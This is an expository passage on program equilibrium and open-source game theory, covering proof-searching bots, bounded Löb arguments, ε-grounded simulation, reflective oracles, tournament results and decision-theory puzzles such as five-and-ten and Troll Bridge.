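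Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of the match in their system by swapping the two actions, the same method that relates two DUPOCs to two CUPODs. The swap preserves proofs and their lengths because the axioms of PA don't mention c_C or c_D, and the added axiom still holds when c_C and c_D are exchanged.

The exchange also has to turn sentences about DUPOC into sentences about CUPOD. It would leave an ordinary numeral for DUPOC's text unchanged, so Duclaux and colleagues give each program a name that contains the constants. DUPOC's name refers to DUPOC if c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, and exchanging the constants in it produces CUPOD's name.

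The outcome then follows in a few lines:

1. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)".
2. CUPOD(k) looks for a proof of "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)".
3. Exchanging the actions turns each of these sentences into the other, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
4. If both had one, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. Each program would then have proved a false sentence, which is impossible in a sound system.
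5. So neither search succeeds. DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates, and they earn 3 and −1.

This argument works at every k, including values far below DUPOC's threshold for cooperating with its own copy, but it requires both programs to have the same limit. It also relies on the symmetry of S, so it doesn't necessarily determine the outcome of the match in a system that treats the two actions differently.

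### What the computer has checked

Mistakes are easy to miss in an argument about proof lengths that is checked only by hand, as the gap in Critch's published proof shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore verified their results in Lean. The bound on E takes up about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of Lean code.

They also worked out the matches between twelve programs: the two constant programs, DUPOC, CUPOD, CIMCIC, a counterpart of CIMCIC with the two actions exchanged, four programs that run their opponents, and two "trolls" that single out one opponent. These make 78 pairings, counting each program against its own copy. Lean proofs settle 69 of them, some for every k and others only for all sufficiently large k. The other nine depend on an open question about proof lengths.

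The paper is a recent preprint, and language models wrote most of its Lean code. That matters much less than it would for an ordinary written proof, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every inference, whoever wrote it. The proofs have no unfinished steps and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The kernel cannot check whether the definitions are the right ones, but the human authors designed those.

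### When a search fails

In each of the nine unsettled matches, a program has to prove that another program's search will fail. The proof that a successful search finds is enough to show that it succeeded, but the obvious evidence that a search fails is a record of the whole search, which is much longer than the limit.

One might hope that there is always a shorter way to show it. Suppose that whenever a search with limit k fails, some proof of at most k symbols establishes what the searching program then does. Duclaux and colleagues refute this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, and otherwise defects:

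A ↔ □ₖ¬A.

If the program found a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. Since S is sound, the search fails and the program defects. "This program defects" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most k symbols. S can still prove it by checking every candidate, so a proof that a search failed can be longer than the search's own limit. How much longer is unknown in general.

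The difficulty arises even in a match that looks simple. One of the two trolls cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is the same as CUPOD(k)'s. DUPOC's text is different, so the troll's search fails and it cooperates with DUPOC at every k. To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) must find a proof, also of at most k symbols, that the troll's search fails. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and earns 3.

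The unsettled matches are connected to the consistency of S. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S can't prove that it is consistent, but it can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking all the proofs up to that length. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(n) in S needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0. Nobody seems to know whether about n symbols are enough, a question Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem.

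They prove that if DUPOC(k) found a proof of the troll's cooperation, S could prove Con(n) in slightly more than k symbols, for an n slightly below k. Showing that DUPOC cooperates with the troll for all large k would therefore solve the bounded consistency problem. If proofs of Con(n) must be much longer than n, DUPOC defects.

### PrudentBot with one limit for both checks

PrudentBot always has to show that a search fails, because it also checks whether the opponent defects against DefectBot. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, PrudentBot(k) cooperates if S can prove, in at most k symbols each, that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot(k) and that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

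Suppose this program plays against a copy of itself. The copy would defect against DefectBot because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates would fail. To succeed, the second check must therefore find a proof, at most k symbols long, that a search with the same limit fails. The table shows what follows for large k if such proofs fit within the limit and if they are too long.

| Opponent of PrudentBot(k) | If the proofs are too long | If the proofs fit |
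|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects, opponent cooperates | The same |
| DefectBot | Both defect | The same |
| DUPOC(k) | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| CIMCIC(k) | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD(k) | PrudentBot defects, opponent cooperates | Both defect |
| Its own copy | Both defect | Both cooperate |

In the first case, this PrudentBot never reaches mutual cooperation with the proof-searching programs in the table. It exploits CUPOD, but it earns 0 against DUPOC, CIMCIC and a copy of itself, as DefectBot would.

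Barasz and colleagues claimed in 2014 that all their theorems carry over to limited searches with the right parameters. Two years later, Critch more cautiously expected their other programs to have limited counterparts, and thought that perhaps all the theorems of GL did too. PrudentBot's cooperation with its own copy is a test of the 2014 claim. Nobody has shown that this cooperation carries over when both checks have the same limit and both search for proofs in S.

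But the original PrudentBot looked for the second proof in a different theory, PA+1, where the consistency of PA is an axiom, and a limited version can do the same. It then has to prove only that *if* S is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot. Suppose the opponent is its own copy. If the copy found a proof that DefectBot cooperates, S would be inconsistent, because S also proves that DefectBot defects. This argument is the same for every k, so for a particular k its length is only a multiple of log k, which is well within the limit when k is large. S can therefore prove that the second check succeeds for all large k. A proof of mutual cooperation within the limit is then enough to make both copies cooperate, and the bounded Löb theorem shows that they do.

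Another option is to keep both searches in S and give the second one a much higher limit. If the limit is high enough, S can check the copy's failed search candidate by candidate. S can prove that this works without assuming its own consistency. If the copy's search had succeeded, S would have a proof of a contradiction little more than k symbols long, and could then prove anything, including the sentence that the second check requires. The disadvantage is that checking every candidate may take a number of symbols exponential in k.

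The 2014 claim therefore holds for this match if "parameters" includes a separate theory or limit for each check. This doesn't show that it holds for all the theorems, because each proof that uses an unlimited box needs its own count of symbols, and two rules that are equivalent without limits may behave differently with them.

### A population of programs

Duclaux and colleagues also used the settled matches to study which programs would survive in a population. They included eight of their twelve programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and the four that run their opponents. In their model, programs meet at random and receive the standard payoffs, and a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. They ran the model from 1,000 random starting mixtures and treated the unsettled matches as if the required proofs were too long.

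All 1,000 populations ended with every program cooperating, although a population of DefectBots is also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in every run. In 955 runs, it survived alongside both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. These three cooperate with one another, so none has an advantage once the other programs are gone.

The result depends somewhat on the programs and assumptions. With the two trolls added, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. One troll helps DefectBot by cooperating with it and defecting against DUPOC. Adding CIMCIC and its counterpart as well brought the figure back to 100%. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the unsettled matches, the figure was 95.9%.

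None of these populations included PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot, one of the three survivors, and earns 3 from that match. TitForTatBot's simulation reveals this exploitation, so TitForTatBot defects and PrudentBot earns 0. If its second check is suitable, PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC and earns 2. The survivors earn 2 from every match, so PrudentBot would then do better and spread wherever CooperateBots are more than twice as common as TitForTatBots.

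## Simulating the opponent instead of proving things about it

A proof search needs an opponent whose text PA can reason about, and nobody can carry out the search when its limit is large. Running the opponent is easier, since the program doing it doesn't have to analyze the opponent's text. But two programs that run each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) solves this by giving each program a small chance of cooperating without running its opponent.

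### A small chance of cooperating outright

Let ε be a fixed probability, such as 0.05. Oesterheld's program is the ε-grounded FairBot, and in the notation used for the quine its template is

```
t = #; me = fill(t, t);
with probability ε return C;
otherwise run opponent on input me and return its action
```

Without the second line this is the matching program M. The second line ends the regress between two copies, as in this example:

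1. The first program does not cooperate outright, so it runs the second.
2. The second program does not cooperate outright either, so it runs the first again.
3. This time the first program draws the ε branch and returns C.
4. The second program copies that action and returns C.
5. The original call to the first program copies it too and returns C.

Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the probability that one player's action takes more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. At ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains need more than 100. The innermost run cooperates and every other run copies that action, so both players always cooperate.

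Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. The innermost run corresponds to the first round and each enclosing run to a later one, although the players meet only once.

### What a deviator can earn

Suppose that a player replaces one of the two copies with a program that cooperates with probability q. The remaining ε-grounded FairBot runs this program separately from the real match, with fresh random numbers, so it cooperates with probability

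p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

With the standard payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. The deviator therefore earns 3p − q on average, which is

3ε + q(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, this increases with q, so the best reply is to cooperate with certainty and earn 2. At exactly 2/3, every reply earns 2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) states that two programs with different values of ε cooperate and form a program equilibrium if neither value exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above 0. So the other program can be M itself.

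A larger ε shortens the calculation but makes defection more rewarding:

| ε | Mean number of runs in self-play | DefectBot's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.67 |

Strictly speaking, the program is exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates when its opponent defects. But its average payoff against the deviator is 3q − p = q(2 + ε) − ε, so it loses at most ε on average. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it doesn't meet Binmore's requirement.

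The calculation assumes that the opponent cannot tell a simulation from the real match. An opponent that could tell them apart would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the match, and earn 3. The input is the same in both cases, but on a real computer the opponent might distinguish them by checking the clock or the record of active calls. If the opponent never returns an action, the program simulating it never returns one either. Oesterheld assumes that every program halts, or that the rules assign a default action, such as defection, to one that doesn't.

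### Why the probabilities have only one solution

Two copies of M must satisfy p = p, which every probability solves. For two ε-grounded FairBots the equation is

p = ε + (1 − ε)p.

Subtracting (1 − ε)p from both sides gives εp = ε, so p = 1 is the only solution for any ε > 0. Each layer of simulation multiplies the probability of defection by 1 − ε, so that probability approaches 0 as the number of layers grows.

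The default action determines whether the programs cooperate. If they defected with probability ε and otherwise copied their opponent, the equation would be p = (1 − ε)p, whose only solution is p = 0. Cooperation in the innermost run leads to cooperation in all the runs outside it, just as cooperation at world 0 led to cooperation at all the worlds above it for the original FairBot.

Probabilities also help with equations that have no solution in definite actions. If a player that matches its opponent's action meets one that does the opposite of its opponent's action, the rule A ↔ ¬A becomes p = 1 − p, which has the solution p = 1/2. More generally, if the opponent cooperates with probability f(p) when the player cooperates with probability p, the matching rule requires p = f(p). This equation has a solution whenever f is continuous, because f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at most 0 at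 p = 1, so it must equal 0 at some p from 0 to 1.

With a small ε, a program can get close to this solution by simulating its opponent. Suppose the ε-grounded FairBot plays a program that simulates it and does the opposite. FairBot's probability of cooperating, p, then satisfies p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p), which gives p = 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.513 at ε = 0.05. At that ε, FairBot earns about 0.95 on average and its opponent about 1.05, whereas the opponent could have earned 2 by cooperating.

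Having a solution doesn't make a rule good, as the nested rule shows. Suppose that a player cooperates with the probability that the two players' independently drawn actions agree. This gives

p = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or equivalently (1 − q)(1 − 2p) = 0.

Against DefectBot, q is 0 and p must be 1/2. This removes the contradiction, but the player now cooperates with a defector half the time and loses 0.5 on average. Against CooperateBot, every p is still a solution. Two followers can both cooperate with certainty or both cooperate half the time. This was the only case where the plain rule had a single good solution, and the probabilistic version adds a second.

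### Reflective oracles

Simulation produces only samples of what an opponent does. A player could instead ask a device how likely the opponent is to cooperate, but if both players do this, each answer depends on the other. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that such a device can answer consistently if it sometimes answers at random.

A reflective oracle takes a program and a number r, and answers the question "does this program return C with probability greater than r?" The program may itself consult the oracle. For programs that always halt, the requirements are:

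- If the probability is greater than r, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is less than r, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly r, the oracle may answer yes or no, with any probabilities.

A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will cooperate with probability greater than 1/2, then defect if the answer is yes and cooperate if it is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program cooperates with probability exactly 1/2, and the third requirement allows the random answer.

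To show that a consistent oracle exists for all programs at once, we can start with any table that assigns each question a probability of being answered yes. The table determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers the requirements allow. We need a table whose entries are all allowed by the behaviour it produces. A fixed-point argument for continuous functions doesn't work, because the required answer jumps from no to yes when a program's probability passes r.

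Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers this case. It applies to rules that assign a set of allowed values to each point, and under suitable conditions it guarantees that some point belongs to its own set. One condition is that each set must be convex, meaning it contains everything between any two of its members. At the threshold, where the answer jumps between "always yes" and "always no", a set containing only those two answers would not be convex. Allowing every random mixture of the two makes it convex. The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem because there are infinitely many questions.

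A matching player could draw a random number r between 0 and 1, ask the oracle whether the opponent's probability of cooperating is greater than r, and cooperate if the answer is yes. (A real program would have to draw the digits of r as it needed them.) The player then cooperates with the same probability as the opponent, without running the opponent. But when two such players meet, the only requirement is that their probabilities be equal, so different reflective oracles can give different outcomes, including mutual defection.

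*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes that replacing proofs with probabilistic prediction lost the "Löbian handshake", in which Löb's theorem makes two FairBots cooperate. It discusses NicerBot, a program whose probability of cooperating is its opponent's plus ε, capped at 1. Two NicerBots can't each be more likely to cooperate than the other, so the only solution is that both cooperate with certainty. The extra ε again selects one solution from many, this time without a chain of simulations.

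No program can compute the oracle's probabilities. If one could, a second program could estimate how likely the oracle is to answer yes when asked whether that second program cooperates with probability above r = 1/2. It could then always cooperate if the estimate is below 1/2 and always defect otherwise. If the estimate were reasonably accurate, the oracle would be wrong in both cases. The earlier program that did the opposite of the oracle's answer caused no contradiction because it received only one random answer, not the probability of that answer.

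Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means that a program can approach the oracle's probabilities by repeatedly revising its guesses, although nobody can in general tell when a guess is close enough. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor used this result to build a limit-computable class of strategies for a wide range of games. The class contains every computable strategy, as well as best replies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face.

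A player's behaviour can also depend on the opponent's description without depending on the opponent's output, which avoids the circularity. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player chooses a number, and a fixed formula turns both numbers into each player's probability of cooperating. A coupling strength γ measures how much the opponent's number counts compared with the player's own. Players then adjust their numbers gradually to increase their own payoffs. With the standard payoffs, players who both start near even odds move towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3 and towards defection if it is below. This is because raising one's own probability of cooperating lowers one's payoff by 1 per unit, while the opponent's response raises it by 3γ, so the player gains when 3γ exceeds 1.

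### Do simulators and proof searchers cooperate?

One of the three tests set at the start was whether programs with different code cooperate. Oesterheld's 2022 note applies a demanding version of this test by pairing the ε-grounded FairBot with programs that search for proofs. The note mostly ignores limits on proof length.

Take DUPOC as the first program and the ε-grounded FairBot as the second. Let A mean that DUPOC cooperates, and let B mean that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whatever random numbers it draws. PA can verify two facts from the texts:

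1. □B → A. DUPOC cooperates if it finds a proof of B.
2. A → B. If DUPOC cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot returns C in both branches, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.

Together these facts give □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, so DUPOC finds the proof and both programs cooperate. For DUPOC, playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is much like playing against a copy of itself. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because the implication it has to prove is the second fact with CIMCIC in place of DUPOC.

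PA has no built-in notion of probability, but these proofs hardly need one. We can treat the program's random numbers as an input string of zeros and ones. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the program cooperates outright when the first n digits are all 0. A proof in PA can then treat strings that begin this way and strings that don't as two separate cases.

PrudentBot needs a change because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. If PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with certainty, it defects against the ε-grounded FairBot. At ε = 0.05, PrudentBot then earns 0.15 and FairBot loses 0.05, when each could have earned 2. Oesterheld therefore relaxes this requirement, so that the opponent must provably defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 in this example.

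With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium as long as ε is at most 2/3. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all of them. Programmers therefore don't have to agree in advance on whether to use simulation or proof, which is a stronger kind of robustness than tolerance for added comments. But a match against a proof-based program may be impossible to carry out, because the ε-grounded FairBot has to run its opponent's entire proof search with probability 1 − ε.

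### Three players and shared random numbers

In a game with three players, a program may need to know what both others do. If each run starts two more with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε on average. This is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the number of simulations can grow forever. The probability s that a run ends then satisfies s = ε + (1 − ε)s² and equals ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05, the calculation ends only about 5% of the time.

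*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by fixing in advance how deep each program's simulations will go. Each program receives a random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, and its time step is how many of them come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, the program is at time step 3. It runs all the programs on the same sequence without the first number, then without the first two, and then without the first three. These runs are at time steps 2, 1 and 0. A program at time step 0 acts without running anything, so the simulations always end.

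The program now has a history of play from several imaginary rounds, so it can punish whoever defected first. The earlier version had only the opponent's last action. Many of the runs are duplicates, so a program that starts each one afresh has an infinite expected running time when ε is small. Storing and reusing the results makes the expected time finite, with only polynomial growth as ε shrinks.

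The payoffs that such programs can sustain depend on whether they share their random numbers. If they all receive the same random sequence and ε is small enough, they can sustain every payoff that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows, except those that leave some player with only the minimum that the others could impose. The players can also coordinate their random choices, which Tennenholtz's programs could not do.

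This is no longer true without shared numbers. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The others can stop this only if at least two pirates hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Punishing a defector therefore requires two pirates to act together.

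Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4 and uses the random numbers so that its simulated actions agree at all time steps within any one chain of simulations. Each of the other pirates then detects defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Even if each hires a lawyer whenever they detect it, both do so with probability only 9/16. When the first pirate actually defects, its average payoff is 9 × 9/16 + 14 × 7/16, or about 11.2. When it cooperates, the others may have hired lawyers unnecessarily, and its average payoff is about 9.4. Its overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66.

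Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation can avoid this problem if the programs use each other's texts only by running them and can't punish a deviator by refusing to halt. Every such program can be treated as if it were at some random time step, where it can detect only deviations from earlier steps. A deviator who waits for a late enough step will escape joint punishment too often. Tennenholtz's programs don't have this problem because they compare texts and detect any change with certainty.

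Cleverer simulation does help in some other games. Suppose the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player can then keep all $6 or return $4. If the first player runs one simulation of the second player and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, the second player earns $2 by always returning $4. Keeping everything a quarter of the time earns more, $2.25 on average, because one simulation will usually show the $4 being returned. If the first player runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, that average falls to about $1.69, and always returning $4 is the best reply.

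Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for independently chosen strategies, without shared randomness, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs is such a game, since cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The theorem covers the lopsided arrangement from earlier, in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time.

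### What submitted programs did

In 2013 the forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which 21 programs played each other once, each with access to its opponent's source code. A program that took more than ten seconds to return an action scored worse than if it had defected. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three programs ignored the source code and chose at random, with the winner favouring defection.

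According to the participants' comments, several programs that simulated their opponents used timers to deal with the regress. Like the programs T(n), they stopped a simulation that took too long and then defected, which ends the regress without producing cooperation. Another entry, which its author described as a mimic with an extra check, contained a random branch with a probability of 1 in 100. Such a branch could end a regress, but it isn't clear from the comments whether that was its purpose. The mimic's author had expected more mimics and more mutual cooperation.

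One entry exploited the timers' weakness. It cooperated with CooperateBots, but against everyone else it waited nine seconds before defecting, so any program that ran it twice exceeded the limit. It also included a test for detecting simulation, which its author called a long shot. When a reader repeated the tournament 100 times to reduce the effect of luck, this program came first on average, the mimic came second, and the original winner came third. Random programs did well partly because a simulation of one can cooperate even though the program then defects in the match. The field also had few programs that would have rewarded cooperation, so we can learn little from the results about how random play would do against ε-grounded FairBots.

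Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. In the main experiment, Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and rewrote them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. Each program received its own text and its opponent's current text. The first versions used the opponent's text the most. Later versions relied mainly on the opponent's past moves, often with rules similar to tit-for-tat.

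The study doesn't discuss what happens when two programs run each other. The question doesn't arise for rules of this kind, because each decision depends only on earlier rounds. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, one program did simulate its opponent. For each of its own possible moves, it predicted the opponent's reply with a simple rule. The model had taken this rule from the opponent's previous version and written it into the new program. The prediction never called the opponent's actual program, so it couldn't cause a regress, but it would have been wrong if the opponent had changed its rule.

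In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, even if their texts differ. The model wrote each pair independently, using methods such as keyword searches to compare texts. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These programs are much more tolerant than CliqueBot, but a program that contains the right keywords might pass a keyword search and then defect.

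## When one agent reasons about its own choice

An agent can run into this kind of circularity without an opponent. It might calculate the payoff of each available action and then take the action with the highest payoff. Since it will take only one action, its calculation for each of the others assumes something false about what it does. If the agent can prove that such an assumption is false, it can also prove that the assumption implies any payoff.

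### Choosing by proof

Let the agent be a program inside a larger program, the universe, which runs the agent and returns its payoff u. The agent has the text of both programs and decides as follows:

```
for each action a, look for a number n such that PA proves "if I take a, then u = n";
return the action with the highest n
```

This is a formal version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent following the theory chooses as if it were deciding its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. When the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy, PA can prove from the two programs' texts that they take the same action. With the standard payoffs, PA therefore proves "if I cooperate, I get 2" and "if I defect, I get 0", so the agent cooperates.

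A simpler method than proof search is to have someone find and mark the places in the universe's text where the agent's action matters, then fill in each action in turn and compute the payoff. But if the copy has different variable names and nobody has marked it, the calculation holds the copy's action fixed, and defection dominates again. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, keeps the proof search because he wants to study agents that can recognize their own copies by deduction. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) draws the same contrast with two characters. Alexei exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with an environment outside him, while Emmy is part of the world she reasons about.

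### The five-and-ten problem

Put a $5 bill and a $10 bill in front of the agent and let it take one. Write F for "the agent takes the $5" and T for "the agent takes the $10". PA easily proves F → u = 5 and T → u = 10. The danger is that the agent finds a proof of another sentence first:

X = "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", or T → u = 0.

Suppose that the agent would find a proof of X, if there is one, before any other proof about the $10. PA can then reason about the agent's program:

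1. If X has a proof, the agent finds it and records a payoff of 0 for the $10.
2. The agent also records 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5.
3. T is then false, which makes X true, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

So the proof exists, the agent finds it, and the agent takes the $5. The statement PA proved, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing", is vacuously true because the agent never takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen calls such conditionals spurious counterfactuals. The same kind of vacuous truth makes DIMCID defect against everyone.

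The argument can't work for every agent. If it did, we could swap the two bills and also prove "if the agent takes the $5, it gets nothing", and the agent would have to take both bills. Whether the argument works depends on step 1, which goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it first". PA can prove that step only if it can prove enough about the order in which the agent searches.

### Which search orders fail

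Benson-Tilsen works out exactly which orders of questions are dangerous in a simple model. Like the original FairBot, the agent can ask an oracle what PA proves. For each action, it goes through a list of possible payoffs in order, asking about each one until the oracle answers yes.

Whatever the lists are, the agent records either the action's true payoff or the first payoff on that action's list. Suppose the oracle confirms a wrong payoff before the agent gets to the true one. PA also proves the true one, so it proves two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore that the agent does not take that action. PA then proves every conditional that assumes the agent takes it, including the one for the first payoff on the list, so the agent stops there and records that payoff.

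The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and the first item on each list. Leaving ties aside, it takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff on the $10 list is less than both 5 and the first payoff on the $5 list. In that case, if there is a proof that the agent won't take the $10, the agent records a lower value for the $10 than for the $5, whether the value recorded for the $5 is true or spurious, and so takes the $5. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem.

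| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | the $5 |
| 5 | 10 | the $10 |
| 10 | 10 | the $10 |
| 0 | 0 | whichever bill it prefers in a tie |

In the last row, an agent that breaks ties in favour of the $10 makes the right choice for a bad reason. It proves that the $5 would bring it nothing.

A real agent has no oracle and has to search through proofs one at a time. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that gets its proofs from a subroutine and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. The subroutine looks only for a proof of this sentence: "If the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it doesn't it gets at most 5." If the subroutine finds one, the agent takes the $5 and the sentence is true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof to find. The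 agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and ends up with $5 less than it could have had. The subroutine returns only valid proofs, and does harm only by ignoring the natural proofs that an ordinary search would accept.

Nobody has to design such a subroutine on purpose. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it hands over the $10. The natural proof that the $10 is better has to follow this calculation, which the spurious proof can skip. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may find the spurious proof first.

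### Taking any action you can prove you won't take

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair, which Slepnev published in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Before comparing payoffs, the agent asks the oracle whether PA proves that the agent won't take some action. If there is such a proof, the agent takes that action at once. Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe", but its usual name is the chicken rule.

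With this rule, if PA is sound, it never proves that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would respond by taking it and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA can't prove X either, because X and T → u = 10 together imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent therefore finds only the true payoffs and takes the $10. More generally, if PA is sound and proves a payoff for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest payoff. PA cannot prove that the rule works, because the argument assumes that PA is sound.

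Benson-Tilsen shows that in his model nothing weaker is guaranteed to work when payoffs have no upper limit. One action's list starts with the lowest number. Another action's actual payoff may be higher than that number, and then the agent never takes the first action, even if its payoff would be a million times as large. The only safe lists start with an artificial payoff of ∞. An agent with such lists records ∞ for any action it provably won't take, and so takes it, which is the chicken rule in another form.

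The drawback is that the agent prevents itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own program would keep the rule.

The rule is also little help in the program game. Suppose the agent plays against FairBot. To learn that defecting would earn it 0, the agent needs a proof that FairBot would defect too. PA can't prove this, just as it can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA doesn't prove any other payoff for defecting either, so the agent never makes the comparison. Slepnev stops the program in such cases, and he wrote in a comment that he had "no foothold at all" on games where the players' payoffs differ.

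### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT, a version in provability logic, needs no separate chicken rule. The agent starts with the best outcome and checks each action in turn for a proof in PA that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action with such a proof. If there is none, it moves on to the next-best outcome, and if it runs out of outcomes, it takes a default action. This search order replaces the chicken rule because a proof that the agent won't take an action would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome.

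We can run this agent on the chain of worlds. Let it ask about the $5 before the $10:

| World | □(F → u = 10) | □(T → u = 10) | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | the $5 |
| 1 | false | true | the $10 |
| 2 | false | true | the $10 |

The agent takes the $5 only at world 0, but that is enough to stop PA from proving that the agent won't take the $5.

Benja Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal in a limited sense. A decision problem is fair if the payoff provably depends only on the action, not on the program that chose it. For every fair problem that modal logic can express, adding some true axiom to PA lets modal UDT get the best available outcome. The result is limited because the axiom may simply list the actual payoff of each action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a more informative version. On a fair problem, modal UDT does at least as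 well as any rival modal decision theory if modal UDT's axioms can prove what the rival does and what payoff it gets.

The axioms have to vary with the problem. For any such decision theory, we can write a fair problem that computes what the theory would choose in that same problem, gives the second prize to any agent that makes the same choice, and gives the first prize to all other agents. The theory therefore always gets the second prize. A version with stronger axioms can predict the original theory's choice and win the first prize by choosing differently, but we can write a similar problem in which that version always gets the second prize.

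### Troll Bridge

Both repairs remove conditionals that PA proves by first proving that the agent won't act. Sam Eisenstat found an example in which the bad conditional has a different source. *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* presents the example as two short programs. It was later retold as a story and named Troll Bridge. The agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying yields 5. Crossing yields 10 if PA is consistent, but if PA is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and crossing yields 0. The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays.

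Write K for "the agent crosses". Crossing pays 10 exactly when PA is consistent, so the agent's rule is

K ↔ □(K → ¬□⊥).

Replacing the K inside the box with ⊤ gives □¬□⊥, which by Gödel's second theorem is equivalent to □⊥, so the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. PA can prove this equivalence, so it proves that crossing has a payoff of 0.

The agent reasons, "If I cross, I must have found a proof that crossing yields 10. From that proof, PA can prove that I cross and that the bridge holds, and therefore that PA is consistent. Only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, so the bridge collapses." The agent therefore stays and gets 5, although PA is in fact consistent and the bridge would have held.

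The chicken rule never applies here, because PA doesn't prove that the agent stays. Proving that would amount to proving PA's consistency.

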